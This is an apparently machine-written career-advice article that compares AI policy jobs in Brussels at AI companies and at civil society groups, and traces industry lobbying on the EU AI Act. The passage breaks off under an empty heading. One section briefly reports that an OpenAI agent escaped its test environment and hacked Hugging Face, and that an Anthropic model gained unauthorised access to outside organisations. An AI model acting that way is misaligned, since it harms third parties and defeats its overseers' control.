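# Policy jobs in Brussels during the AI Act: AI companies or civil society

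## The AI Act and the two kinds of policy job in Brussels

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, in 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages, some of which are still to come. A small labour market has grown up around it in Brussels. Some of the jobs are inside the EU institutions, and many of the others are at AI companies or civil society organisations. AI companies hire people to inform and influence lawmakers and officials, work known as government affairs or public policy. Civil society organisations, here mainly digital-rights groups, lobbying watchdogs and AI safety organisations, hire people to inform and influence the same lawmakers and officials for non-commercial ends.

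Someone who wants the EU to govern advanced AI well could apply to an AI company or a civil society organisation. In the summer of 2026, Google's *Government Affairs and Public Policy Analyst* advertised a Brussels post with a base salary of €80,000 to €82,000. A few weeks later, *AI Governance Roles, European Team* (2026), from the non-profit The Future Society, offered €69,500 to an associate with two to five years' experience. Both employers want people who understand EU lawmaking, write well and get on with officials. The daily work in either job depends largely on the stage the law has reached.

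### What the Act regulates

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or policing. Their makers must manage risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. The Act imposes a lighter duty of disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and almost no duties for other systems.

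General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fit badly into this scheme because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore puts separate duties on the companies that provide them. These companies must generally document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises this part of the law, which matters most for a candidate worried about advanced AI. Parliament and the member states added it after the Commission's 2021 proposal.

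### Who decides, and where outsiders get in

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. It consulted the public on its ideas in 2020 and published its draft in April 2021. Companies and organisations could send written comments at both stages, and they could ask at any time to meet the officials drafting the law.

The draft then went to the European Parliament and the Council, which worked on it in parallel. In Parliament, members tabled thousands of amendments. The most useful thing a lobbyist can write at this stage is a paragraph that a member can table unchanged. In the Council, where national governments sit, the equivalent is a short paper for a ministry or for the diplomats who represent it in Brussels. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament followed in June 2023. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated behind closed doors, in what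 is called a trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. Outsiders cannot attend a trilogue, but they can talk to people who do. Governments can also intervene late. An anonymous Brussels insider, writing career advice in *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), recalled that France and other member states pushed back against the rules for general-purpose models at the very end.

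The Act leaves much of its technical content to documents written after its adoption. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft standards that makers of high-risk systems can use to show that they comply, and outside experts sit on the committees. The AI Office organised a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts chaired the drafting, close to a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets its duties.

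In November 2025 the Commission reopened the AI Act by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several EU digital laws. That sent parts of the text back to Parliament and Council, with the same opportunities for amendments and papers as before. The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Some organisations that use such systems must first assess the effects on fundamental rights, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that this duty now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 as in the 2024 text. Outsiders can work on even this one assessment, because the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for it until 15 January 2027.

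### The company job

Anthropic's advertisement for *External Affairs, Brussels* shows what the work involves. Anthropic wants at least five years' experience in EU digital policy. The hire will analyse proposals, draft submissions to public consultations, set up briefings and demonstrations for officials, and plan campaigns that "move the needle on legislative action". The advertisement mentions driving progress in AI policy and safety, but one of the five duties it lists is partnering with the regional sales team to support commercial efforts "as appropriate". It is unclear how much of the week the sales support would take, so a candidate would do well to ask at interview.

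OpenAI's *EU Policy & Partnerships Manager* works more closely with the legal text. OpenAI looks for experience in reviewing drafts, developing positions and supporting negotiations, and for an existing network among policymakers, regulators and civil society groups. A related post, *EU Member States Policy & Partnerships Lead, Global Affairs*, covers national governments and can be based in Dublin, Paris, Madrid or Brussels. Google has divided the work in a similar way. For its *EU Government Affairs and Public Policy Analyst* post, Google sought someone to follow AI legislation, turn it into "actionable internal intelligence" and help explain the company's positions. It preferred candidates who knew the German-speaking or Nordic delegations.

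Microsoft's team is large enough to have different people handle access and messaging. Microsoft's *Government Affairs Director* (2026) describes a director who supplies political intelligence on the Commission and Council and secures access for senior executives. Its *Government Affairs Manager* (2026) describes a manager who runs advocacy campaigns and adapts talking points to each audience. Microsoft says explicitly that the manager needs no expertise in particular policies, so the job may not suit someone who hopes to spend the day on the details of model evaluation.

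Some company posts do centre on safety. OpenAI once advertised for a *European AI Safety Policy Lead*, who would handle the full range of safety policy and support the regional team more broadly with technical knowledge.

### The civil society job

The tasks at The Future Society resemble those in the company advertisements. An analyst tracks new rules and drafts comment letters, briefings and regulatory submissions. An associate builds relationships with policymakers and organises coalitions. A senior associate speaks in public without supervision and will probably manage staff. Associates may also have to help with fundraising and grant proposals, which none of the company advertisements mentions.

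EDRi, a Brussels-based association of more than 50 digital-rights organisations, advertised in June 2026 for a senior policy adviser on AI. The adviser drafts position papers and amendment proposals, coordinates working groups of member organisations and speaks for the network at hearings. EDRi also uses complaints and litigation. Its broad agenda includes biometric surveillance, labour rights and the environmental impact of computing, so a candidate who cares mainly about the risks of the most powerful models could spend little time on them.

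AI safety organisations suit that candidate better. The Future of Life Institute, which also publishes Uuk's newsletter, advertised for an *EU Policy Advocate/Lead* with an application deadline in November 2025. The work was almost entirely on enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models: legal research, support for the AI Office's capacity, and coordination with other groups. Consumer organisations hire too. Some months before the Commission published the Omnibus, BEUC advertised for a *Digital Policy Officer* (2025) to coordinate the European consumer lobby's work on "simplification" of EU digital rules.

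### Pay, entry and whose position it is

Anthropic and OpenAI give no salary in their Brussels advertisements. The figures that other employers published in 2025 and 2026 are these.

| Employer and post | Experience sought | Gross pay |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, director | "Extensive", including inside EU institutions | €131,000–220,900 a year, base |
| Future of Life Institute, advocate or lead | 2 to 10+ years | €75,000–135,000 a year |
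| The Future Society, senior associate | 5+ years | €91,500 a year |
| Google, analyst | 2 years in politics, government or communications; 2 in policy organisations | €80,000–82,000 a year, plus 15% bonus target and equity |
| The Future Society, associate | 2 to 5 years | €69,500 a year |
| EDRi, senior adviser | 4 to 5 years | €65,770 a year for a 32-hour week |
| The Future Society, analyst | 0 to 2 years | €53,900 a year |
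| BEUC, officer | 3+ years | €3,811–4,113 a month |

Companies generally pay more, but the gap varies. The top of the Future of Life Institute's range is above the bottom of Microsoft's. EDRi's salary, scaled up from 32 hours a week to Belgium's standard 38, is about €78,000, close to Google's base for a person with similar experience. Google also offers equity and a target bonus of about €12,000. Job security may be the larger difference at this level. The Google post is permanent, while EDRi offered one year, renewable "subject to funding", and BEUC offered twelve months with the possibility of renewal. At more senior levels, no civil society salary in the table comes near the upper half of Microsoft's range.

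The Future Society hires beginners as analysts, with no experience required. Microsoft advertised a twelve-month Brussels internship in *Government Affairs Internship Opportunities* (2026), and an undated notice for a similar Microsoft traineeship put the pay at €1,829 a month. Talos Network's *AI Policy Leaders Programme* is for people in mid-career, who train online while keeping their jobs, attend a policymaking summit in Brussels, and receive mentoring and placements. The listing offers €5,000 a month, and applications closed on 6 December 2026. An earlier Talos fellowship for graduates centred on a six-month placement, with The Future Society among the hosts.

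People who start on one side can move to the other. Google counts work at a public interest group as qualifying experience, and BEUC counts work at a trade association or consultancy. Microsoft requires its director to have already worked in or very near the EU institutions, which is some reason to consider a third route, working for the regulator. The anonymous insider of 2024 rated this route the largest opportunity, with an expected salary of about $3,000 a month after tax.

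Companies and civil society differ more sharply over who decides what the employee will argue. In a company, the leadership sets the position, which has to fit the business. OpenAI's advert for *Head of EMEA, Global Affairs* describes a person who aligns policy strategies "with technical roadmaps and business objectives". Meta went further and made belief a condition of the job. Its advert for *Public Policy Manager, Competition and AI Foundation Models* asked for "passionate, articulate proponents" of what open-source AI could do for European governments and industry. Policy staff can also influence the company. Meta's manager advises internal teams to "guide development of products and policies", and OpenAI's Brussels manager helps shape the company's approach to EU issues.

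Civil society staff are also limited in what they can say. EDRi's adviser works to a strategy for 2025–2030, BEUC develops its papers with its member organisations, and both job advertisements list funders or donors among the people to keep informed. An adviser who came to think a digital-rights network had the wrong priorities on AI would have to persuade dozens of member organisations. These limits come from the organisation's mission and members, though, and staff don't have to reconcile their arguments about the AI Act with a product launch.

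### The work since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which changed both jobs. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of yearly turnover. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office assumed that companies had used that time to get their documents in order and had either signed the Code of Practice or complied another way.

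During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

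Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the law covers them. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

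Anyone who joined OpenAI's or Anthropic's Brussels team this autumn therefore arrived while the company was answering a regulator's questions about its own conduct. Explaining the company to officials now means explaining those incidents, probably with a lawyer present. The argument over the research exemption could matter more to the company than many amendments.

Civil society staff have also had to learn new work. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, where companies and outside groups advise on how the law is working, elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for the non-commercial side and one from the Portuguese AI company Starkdata for the commercial side. The same month, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders urging full enforcement of the Act and the Code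 of Practice, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report, since the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

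## What the companies asked for and what the law became

While Parliament and the member states were adding duties on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied to limit those duties. Much of what outsiders know about that lobbying comes from freedom of information requests, so the record is incomplete. OpenAI's early lobbying is the easiest to follow because a complete position paper is public.

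### OpenAI's requests, 2022–2023

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published that record in Time magazine. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees never explained what good regulation would look like.

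OpenAI explained its position in September 2022, in a seven-page White Paper for Commission and Council officials. It began with an exemption in the Council's draft that let a provider keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this rewarded companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable measures against it. The objection is a good one. The replacement would also have suited OpenAI, which said it already took such measures, and its effect would have depended largely on who judged what was "reasonable".

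OpenAI also wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment from the April 2022 draft report of Parliament's lead committees. The amendment would have made a system high-risk if its text could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", which describes almost anything GPT-3 generated. OpenAI suggested relying on the Act's disclosure rules instead and amending them if necessary.

On employment and education, OpenAI agreed that a system that decides whom to hire should be high-risk. But one customer was using GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, and test writers could use it to draft questions to edit. The White Paper proposed new wording for both categories, centred on systems that make decisions about people or evaluate their performance. A high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial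 modification". OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety if the company did not expect them to harm anyone and would undo them if they did.

Perrigo reported that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the negotiating position that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, but mistakenly called this the "final text" of the law. The trilogue deal came six months later. Parliament's position left out the amendment on human-like text and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave providers of "foundation models", as powerful general-purpose models were then called, a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of EDRi said, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now said that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

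OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested the overview and that it had used its experience with GPT-3 to comment on the draft at the time. It also said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had backed the separate category for foundation models.

### The papers of 2023

During the trilogue, the companies turned to national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches and campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained some of the companies' papers from the Swedish government. The group's *Byte by byte* described them in November 2023, before the negotiations ended.

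Meta had sent member states a 134-page table modelled on the one the negotiators used. Three columns gave the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. The fourth, where negotiators would record their agreement, gave "Meta's suggestion" for rewording dozens of articles and sub-articles, with reasons. A ministry that agreed with any of these changes could copy the text.

Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, but asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google wrote in September that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. In October the negotiators considered a special tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by outside auditors. Microsoft sent governments an updated position on 13 October, four days before the press reported the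 plan, and asked them to regulate only that tier. Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier, and compared the plan to inspecting how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

The table sets the main requests of 2022 and 2023 beside the law as adopted in 2024.

| Request | Company | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Do not make general-purpose models high-risk by default | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Granted, with separate duties instead |
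| Drop the high-risk category for human-like text | OpenAI | Granted, with disclosure rules instead |
| Leave out job descriptions and test questions | OpenAI | Largely granted, through an exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks |
| Exempt safety updates from new assessments | OpenAI | Partly granted: only changes planned in the first assessment escape |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Granted for companies' own evaluations, but the Commission can appoint experts |
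| Exempt models not on the market | Microsoft | Largely granted for research and development |
| Reject a tier for advanced models | Google | Refused |
| Limit disclosure to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | Refused: chatbots must also identify themselves |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Weakened: a public summary of all training content |
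| Narrow or drop environmental reporting | Microsoft, Google, Meta | Weakened: providers document energy use |

The companies did best on who would count as high-risk and who would check their work, but they failed to stop the general-purpose rules. The tier that Google opposed became the category of models with systemic risk, which carries extra safety and security duties. Corporate Europe Observatory had titled its concluding section "An act with no teeth left" a month before the deal that put those duties into the law.

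In 2023, Microsoft asked for models that were not on the market to be exempt from the law. This was one of the companies' less noticed successes, and it has become important because much of the argument over this summer's OpenAI and Anthropic incidents is about whether the law covers models in testing.

### The Code of Practice

Once the Act was in force, the lobbying moved to the Code of Practice. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with participants and confidential company papers. Its clearest case concerns discrimination. The second draft of the Code listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked for assessment of this risk to become optional, and the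 third draft made it optional.

The copyright provisions changed in a similar way. Google and Microsoft complained that the early drafts reversed the burden of proof. The third draft replaced "due diligence" on datasets bought or borrowed from others with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with a commitment to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

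The companies had unusual leverage over the Code because signing it was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would refuse to sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that a Code without the companies' signatures would be "a joke", so the drafters had to concede "enough to get them to sign". In June, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

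The investigation stopped at the third draft, and the final Code of July 2025 is more mixed. Discrimination stayed off the list of risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess. The four listed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The separate check on other people's datasets disappeared, but signatories must forbid uses that infringe copyright in their terms and build safeguards against infringing output. The safety chapter brought back some of what Microsoft had removed from the Act. Signatories must generally let independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

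### The Digital Omnibus

In September 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on simplifying its digital laws. Meta (2025) answered that the EU should pause the whole AI Act and remove the rules on general-purpose models. It argued mainly that risk comes from how people use a model, so the law should regulate uses. It also criticized the threshold of 10^25 computing operations, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that a capable model may need far less computing than its rivals.

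Google criticised the same threshold but drew a different conclusion. In its submission, *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), it asked for targeted changes and "not an overhaul". It proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and exploring a way to cover models that perform as well with less computing. It also wanted regulators to accept a company's documented, good-faith judgment that its system is not high-risk.

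The Commission published its proposal in November. Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compared the proposal with the industry's requests. Under the 2024 Act, a company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it in a public database. Dot Europe and DigitalEurope, trade associations whose members include large technology companies, both opposed this duty. Dot Europe asked the Commission to end it, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish mandatory registration altogether. The Commission proposed deleting the duty for exempt systems. Google had asked for permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in all AI systems and models, and the Commission proposed extending the existing permission well beyond high-risk systems.

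The associations' other main request was for more time. DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk rules to wait until at least twelve months after the technical standards came out. Parliament and Council instead agreed on fixed dates in May 2026. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Pressure Builds over Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), most high-risk rules will apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and toys from August 2028. The deal also tightened the law by banning "nudification" apps.

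Meta's larger demands failed. The general-purpose rules are still in the Act, the AI Office began enforcing them on schedule in August 2026, and the threshold is still 10^25.

### How the five companies differ

The simplest way to compare the companies is by whether they signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the full Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

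Signing is weak evidence that a company likes the rules, because the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Google signed after months of criticism. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence that it dislikes the rules, and its other activities are consistent with that. In September 2024, less than two weeks after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had singled out the AI Act, Meta coordinated a campaign called "EU needs AI". Its open letter claimed to represent European businesses. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) found that at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received funding from it or had a close partnership with it. The others may well have signed independently, but readers of the letter could not tell which supporters had ties to Meta. In 2026 Meta told the Irish government, which was preparing to chair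 the Council, that the Omnibus "falls significantly short" and that Europe needed a "complete overhaul" of its digital rules.

Microsoft and Google have mostly worked within the law's structure. Microsoft tended to accept a compromise and then argue over its details. When Parliament proposed that companies notify the authorities before exempting themselves from the high-risk rules, Microsoft welcomed the exemption but asked to keep the assessments on file instead, for authorities to request. Google opposed more of the general-purpose rules in 2023, but by 2025 it was asking for adjustments to them.

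OpenAI made most of its detailed requests in 2022. Since then it has supported the Code and called in general terms for simpler rules. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) describes the company as the first US developer to sign the Code. In an earlier version of the blueprint, the company asked the EU to review and simplify its AI rules, as PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* reported.

There is little public evidence of what Anthropic asked for. *Byte by byte* mentions the company only as Amazon's partner, and *Coded for Privileged Access* lists it among the companies invited to workshops for model providers but describes no requests. No Anthropic submission on the Omnibus is known. In its statement on the Code, Anthropic said that the text advanced "transparency, safety and accountability" and praised flexible safety standards. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman confirmed that Anthropic had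 committed to the Code and was discussing its models, including those for cybersecurity, with the EU (Landauro 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). This evidence is compatible with Anthropic having lobbied for stronger rules, for weaker ones or hardly at all, so a candidate who assumes that it behaved better than its rivals in Brussels is relying on its reputation.

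For someone choosing an employer, the difference between Meta's position and those of the other companies is large. In late 2025, a Meta lobbyist had to argue for abolishing the general-purpose rules, while a Google lobbyist had to argue for a higher threshold. Someone who wants strong regulation could at least sometimes defend Google's position in good conscience.

### Did the lobbying cause the changes?

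Companies asked for many things that later happened. The documents seldom show what an official did with a paper after reading it, so it is usually unclear whether the requests caused the changes, although campaigners often conclude that they did.

The influence of OpenAI's White Paper is hard to establish. OpenAI sent it to the Commission and Council, but the amendment on human-like text came from Parliament. In March 2023, six months after the White Paper, Parliament's two lead negotiators made a very similar proposal, that systems that write complex texts without human oversight should be high-risk. Parliament dropped the idea only afterwards. OpenAI was by then meeting members of Parliament too, so its lobbying may still have helped. Opposition from conservative members such as Axel Voss, who said the proposal would make many harmless activities high-risk, may also have helped. The exemption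 for assistive systems has several possible sources too. The Council's position of December 2022 already excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and companies such as Uber were also complaining that the high-risk categories were too broad.

Some requests were also reasonable. Few people would lose any protection because a recruiter used GPT-3 to polish a job advertisement. Even the change on discrimination has a plausible legal explanation. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate. The drafters could have made the change for that reason, without influence from Google or Microsoft. Still, the companies used identical wording and threatened not to sign, and the change appeared in the next draft, so this is one of the stronger cases for influence.

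Governments pushed in the same direction. In October 2022, a month after the White Paper, the US government warned the EU that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). In a second paper, in August 2023, the US government suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the researcher Jascha Bareis attributed their stance to pressure from the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was a founding adviser to Mistral.

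This makes it harder to credit or blame any one of the five companies. France had its own reasons to protect Mistral and would probably have resisted the rules even if OpenAI had never worked on the AI Act. But governments are not a fully separate cause, because companies lobby them too, and Meta wrote its table to do that. The combined pressure also had limits, since the three governments wanted self-regulation but the final law has binding duties and fines.

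How much the companies won also depends on which draft the Act is compared with. The adopted Act is more lenient to general-purpose models than the drafts of early 2023, but much stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal. Events explain part of the tightening since 2021. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. OpenAI lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the law, but ChatGPT probably had a larger effect in the other direction.

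Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns to keep large technology companies away from lawmakers, as the EU tries to do with the tobacco industry. That affects which papers it looks for and how it describes them. But it publishes many of the originals and sometimes reports evidence against its own thesis. For example, in the Omnibus analysis, it and LobbyControl conclude that insurers, more than technology companies, were decisive in weakening the data protection rules on automated decisions.

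The influence of lobbying on the delay to the high-risk rules is harder to judge. The industry had campaigned for a delay for a year, with support from the Trump administration. But the technical standards were also late, and companies would have had to comply without them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Commission's consultations had found "critical bottlenecks", including delays. Companies supplied much of the input to those consultations, but the missing standards were a real problem, and some postponement was likely even without the campaign. The lobbying may have had more effect on the length of the postponement and on what else the Commission put in the same package.

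## What civil society could do with less money and access

Civil society organisations worked on the same drafts as the companies, but they had fewer staff and got into far fewer meetings. The size of the gap depends on which meetings and budgets one counts.

### Meetings

The first two rows below come from Corporate Europe Observatory, the third from LobbyControl and the last from Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group.

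| Count | Total | Companies and trade associations | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) recorded, 2023 to 12 October | 277 | 185 | about 1 in 10 |
| Meetings on AI with senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 | 12 |
| Attendees at five Commission workshops for the Digital Omnibus | 138 | 114 | 9 |
| All logged Commission meetings, December 2024 to April 2026 | 27,523 | no overall figure | 16% |

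The Parliament figures leave out many meetings, because they cover only those that MEPs recorded with an entry mentioning AI. The Commission figures for 2023 cover meetings with commissioners and their closest advisers. Google alone had ten such meetings on AI, while all civil society organisations together had twelve.

The last row does not show an improvement on 2023. Its 16% covers every policy field and more than 1,400 officials, according to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno 2026). Among commissioners' closest advisers, the share of meetings with NGOs fell from 22% under the previous Commission to 16% under this one, according to a Table.Media analysis cited by LobbyControl. NGOs make up 27% of registered organisations, so they get fewer meetings than their numbers would suggest.

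### Budgets and the Transparency Register

Lobbying organisations declare their budgets in the EU's Transparency Register. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's entries, which came to €151 million a year. The total was €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023 (Stieffatre, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). The 2025 figure covers 733 registered groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025). The ten largest spenders account for €49 million, including €10 million from Meta and €7 million from Microsoft (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, but Stieffatre names both among the newcomers adding to the total.

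LobbyControl's 2026 league table gives a much lower figure for the technology industry, €73 million. This is because it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, not because spending halved. Both figures cover all digital law, including the rules for online platforms, so neither measures what the industry spent on the AI Act.

No comparable total exists for civil society. Since September 2021, organisations that register as non-commercial have declared their whole budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget. A digital-rights group's figure therefore includes its research and court cases, so comparing it with Meta's €10 million would overstate the group's lobbying. Staff numbers are easier to interpret. The industry has about 890 full-time lobbyists working on technology policy in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital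 Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. By comparison, EDRi advertised in June 2026 for one adviser on AI.

The register is not very reliable. Registration is voluntary, although many Commission officials may now meet only registered lobbyists. MEPs can still meet anyone. Organisations report their own figures, in ranges, and nobody can fine them for getting the figures wrong. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) identifies Parliament's access badges and the Commission's list of meetings as two exceptions to self-reporting.

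LobbyControl suspects that companies generally declare too little. In 2025, it and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the register's secretariat, which found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported. But only €2.45 million of the €47.7 million in corrections that followed were additions. The rest were reductions and deleted entries, so most of the errors by value were over-reporting. LobbyControl left 16 implausibly large entries out of its 2026 table because of this over-reporting.

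Some of the growth since 2023 may be lobbying that was already happening but had not been registered. Kergueno counted 4,112 new registrations in 2025, compared with hundreds in most earlier years, and attributes the jump largely to new transparency rules. New registrations can't explain the increases at companies that had registered long before, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The industry clearly has far more money for this work than civil society does, but the register can't show how many times more.

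### How the outside groups work

Information requests take staff time but little money. The Commission and many national governments have to answer them, but MEPs do not. The main drawback is delay. Perrigo published the Commission's documents on OpenAI on 20 June 2023, six days after Parliament had adopted its position. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, published the Swedish government's papers while the trilogue was still under way.

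The organisations also supply journalists with numbers and quotations. Euronews, Agence Europe and AFP all used the €151 million figure, which gave two small groups a lot of publicity, although it comes from a single study. The AFP story, *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, 2026), quotes a researcher at the Dutch nonprofit SOMO who compares the AI companies' methods with those of the oil and tobacco industries. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacked teeth, and the objection made the headline of *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

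Drafting amendments takes more work. Corporate Europe Observatory concedes that rights groups struggle to produce anything like Meta's 134-page table of rewordings. A small organisation probably does best to choose a few articles and give finished wording to an MEP who already shares its position. A joint statement with a hundred signatures shows MEPs that a demand has support beyond one group.

Technical work attracts less attention. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) is a reply to a consultation on how the AI Office should run its cases. Taking part in standard-setting is even harder for outsiders. "You need to have a lot of time, and a bit of money," an anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory, adding that most NGOs have neither. The same person said that large companies have whole teams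 working on standards and also pay consultants, who can join the committees without naming their clients. This is one person's account, but sitting on such a committee does take a lot of time for anyone.

### A demand that became law

Civil society's best-known success in the Act is probably the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations must carry out before they use a high-risk system. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no such duty and dealt mainly with the makers of systems. In November 2021 more than a hundred organisations, including EDRi, issued a joint statement calling for every user of a high-risk system to carry out and publish an assessment. Parliament included an assessment in its June 2023 position, and it remained in the Act after the trilogue as Article 27.

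The trilogue considerably narrowed the requirement to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do an assessment. Covered organisations must send the results to the supervising authority, but they need not publish the full assessment. Uuk reports that they will have to use the Commission's template, which the AI Office drafted with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

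It is uncertain how much of this the groups achieved. They made the demand eighteen months before Parliament adopted it, but that doesn't prove they caused the change, just as the timing of OpenAI's White Paper doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the later changes it wanted. The idea also had other sources. EU data protection law already required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data, and the Dutch government published a human rights assessment for algorithms in 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had good reason to credit its allies, says only that Parliament introduced the requirement. The groups very likely helped to put the assessment on the agenda and keep it there, but it is unclear whose wording Parliament used.

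The duty also falls on the organisations that use AI systems. OpenAI and Google had much less reason to fight it than to fight duties on models, which may be part of why it survived.

### A demand that failed

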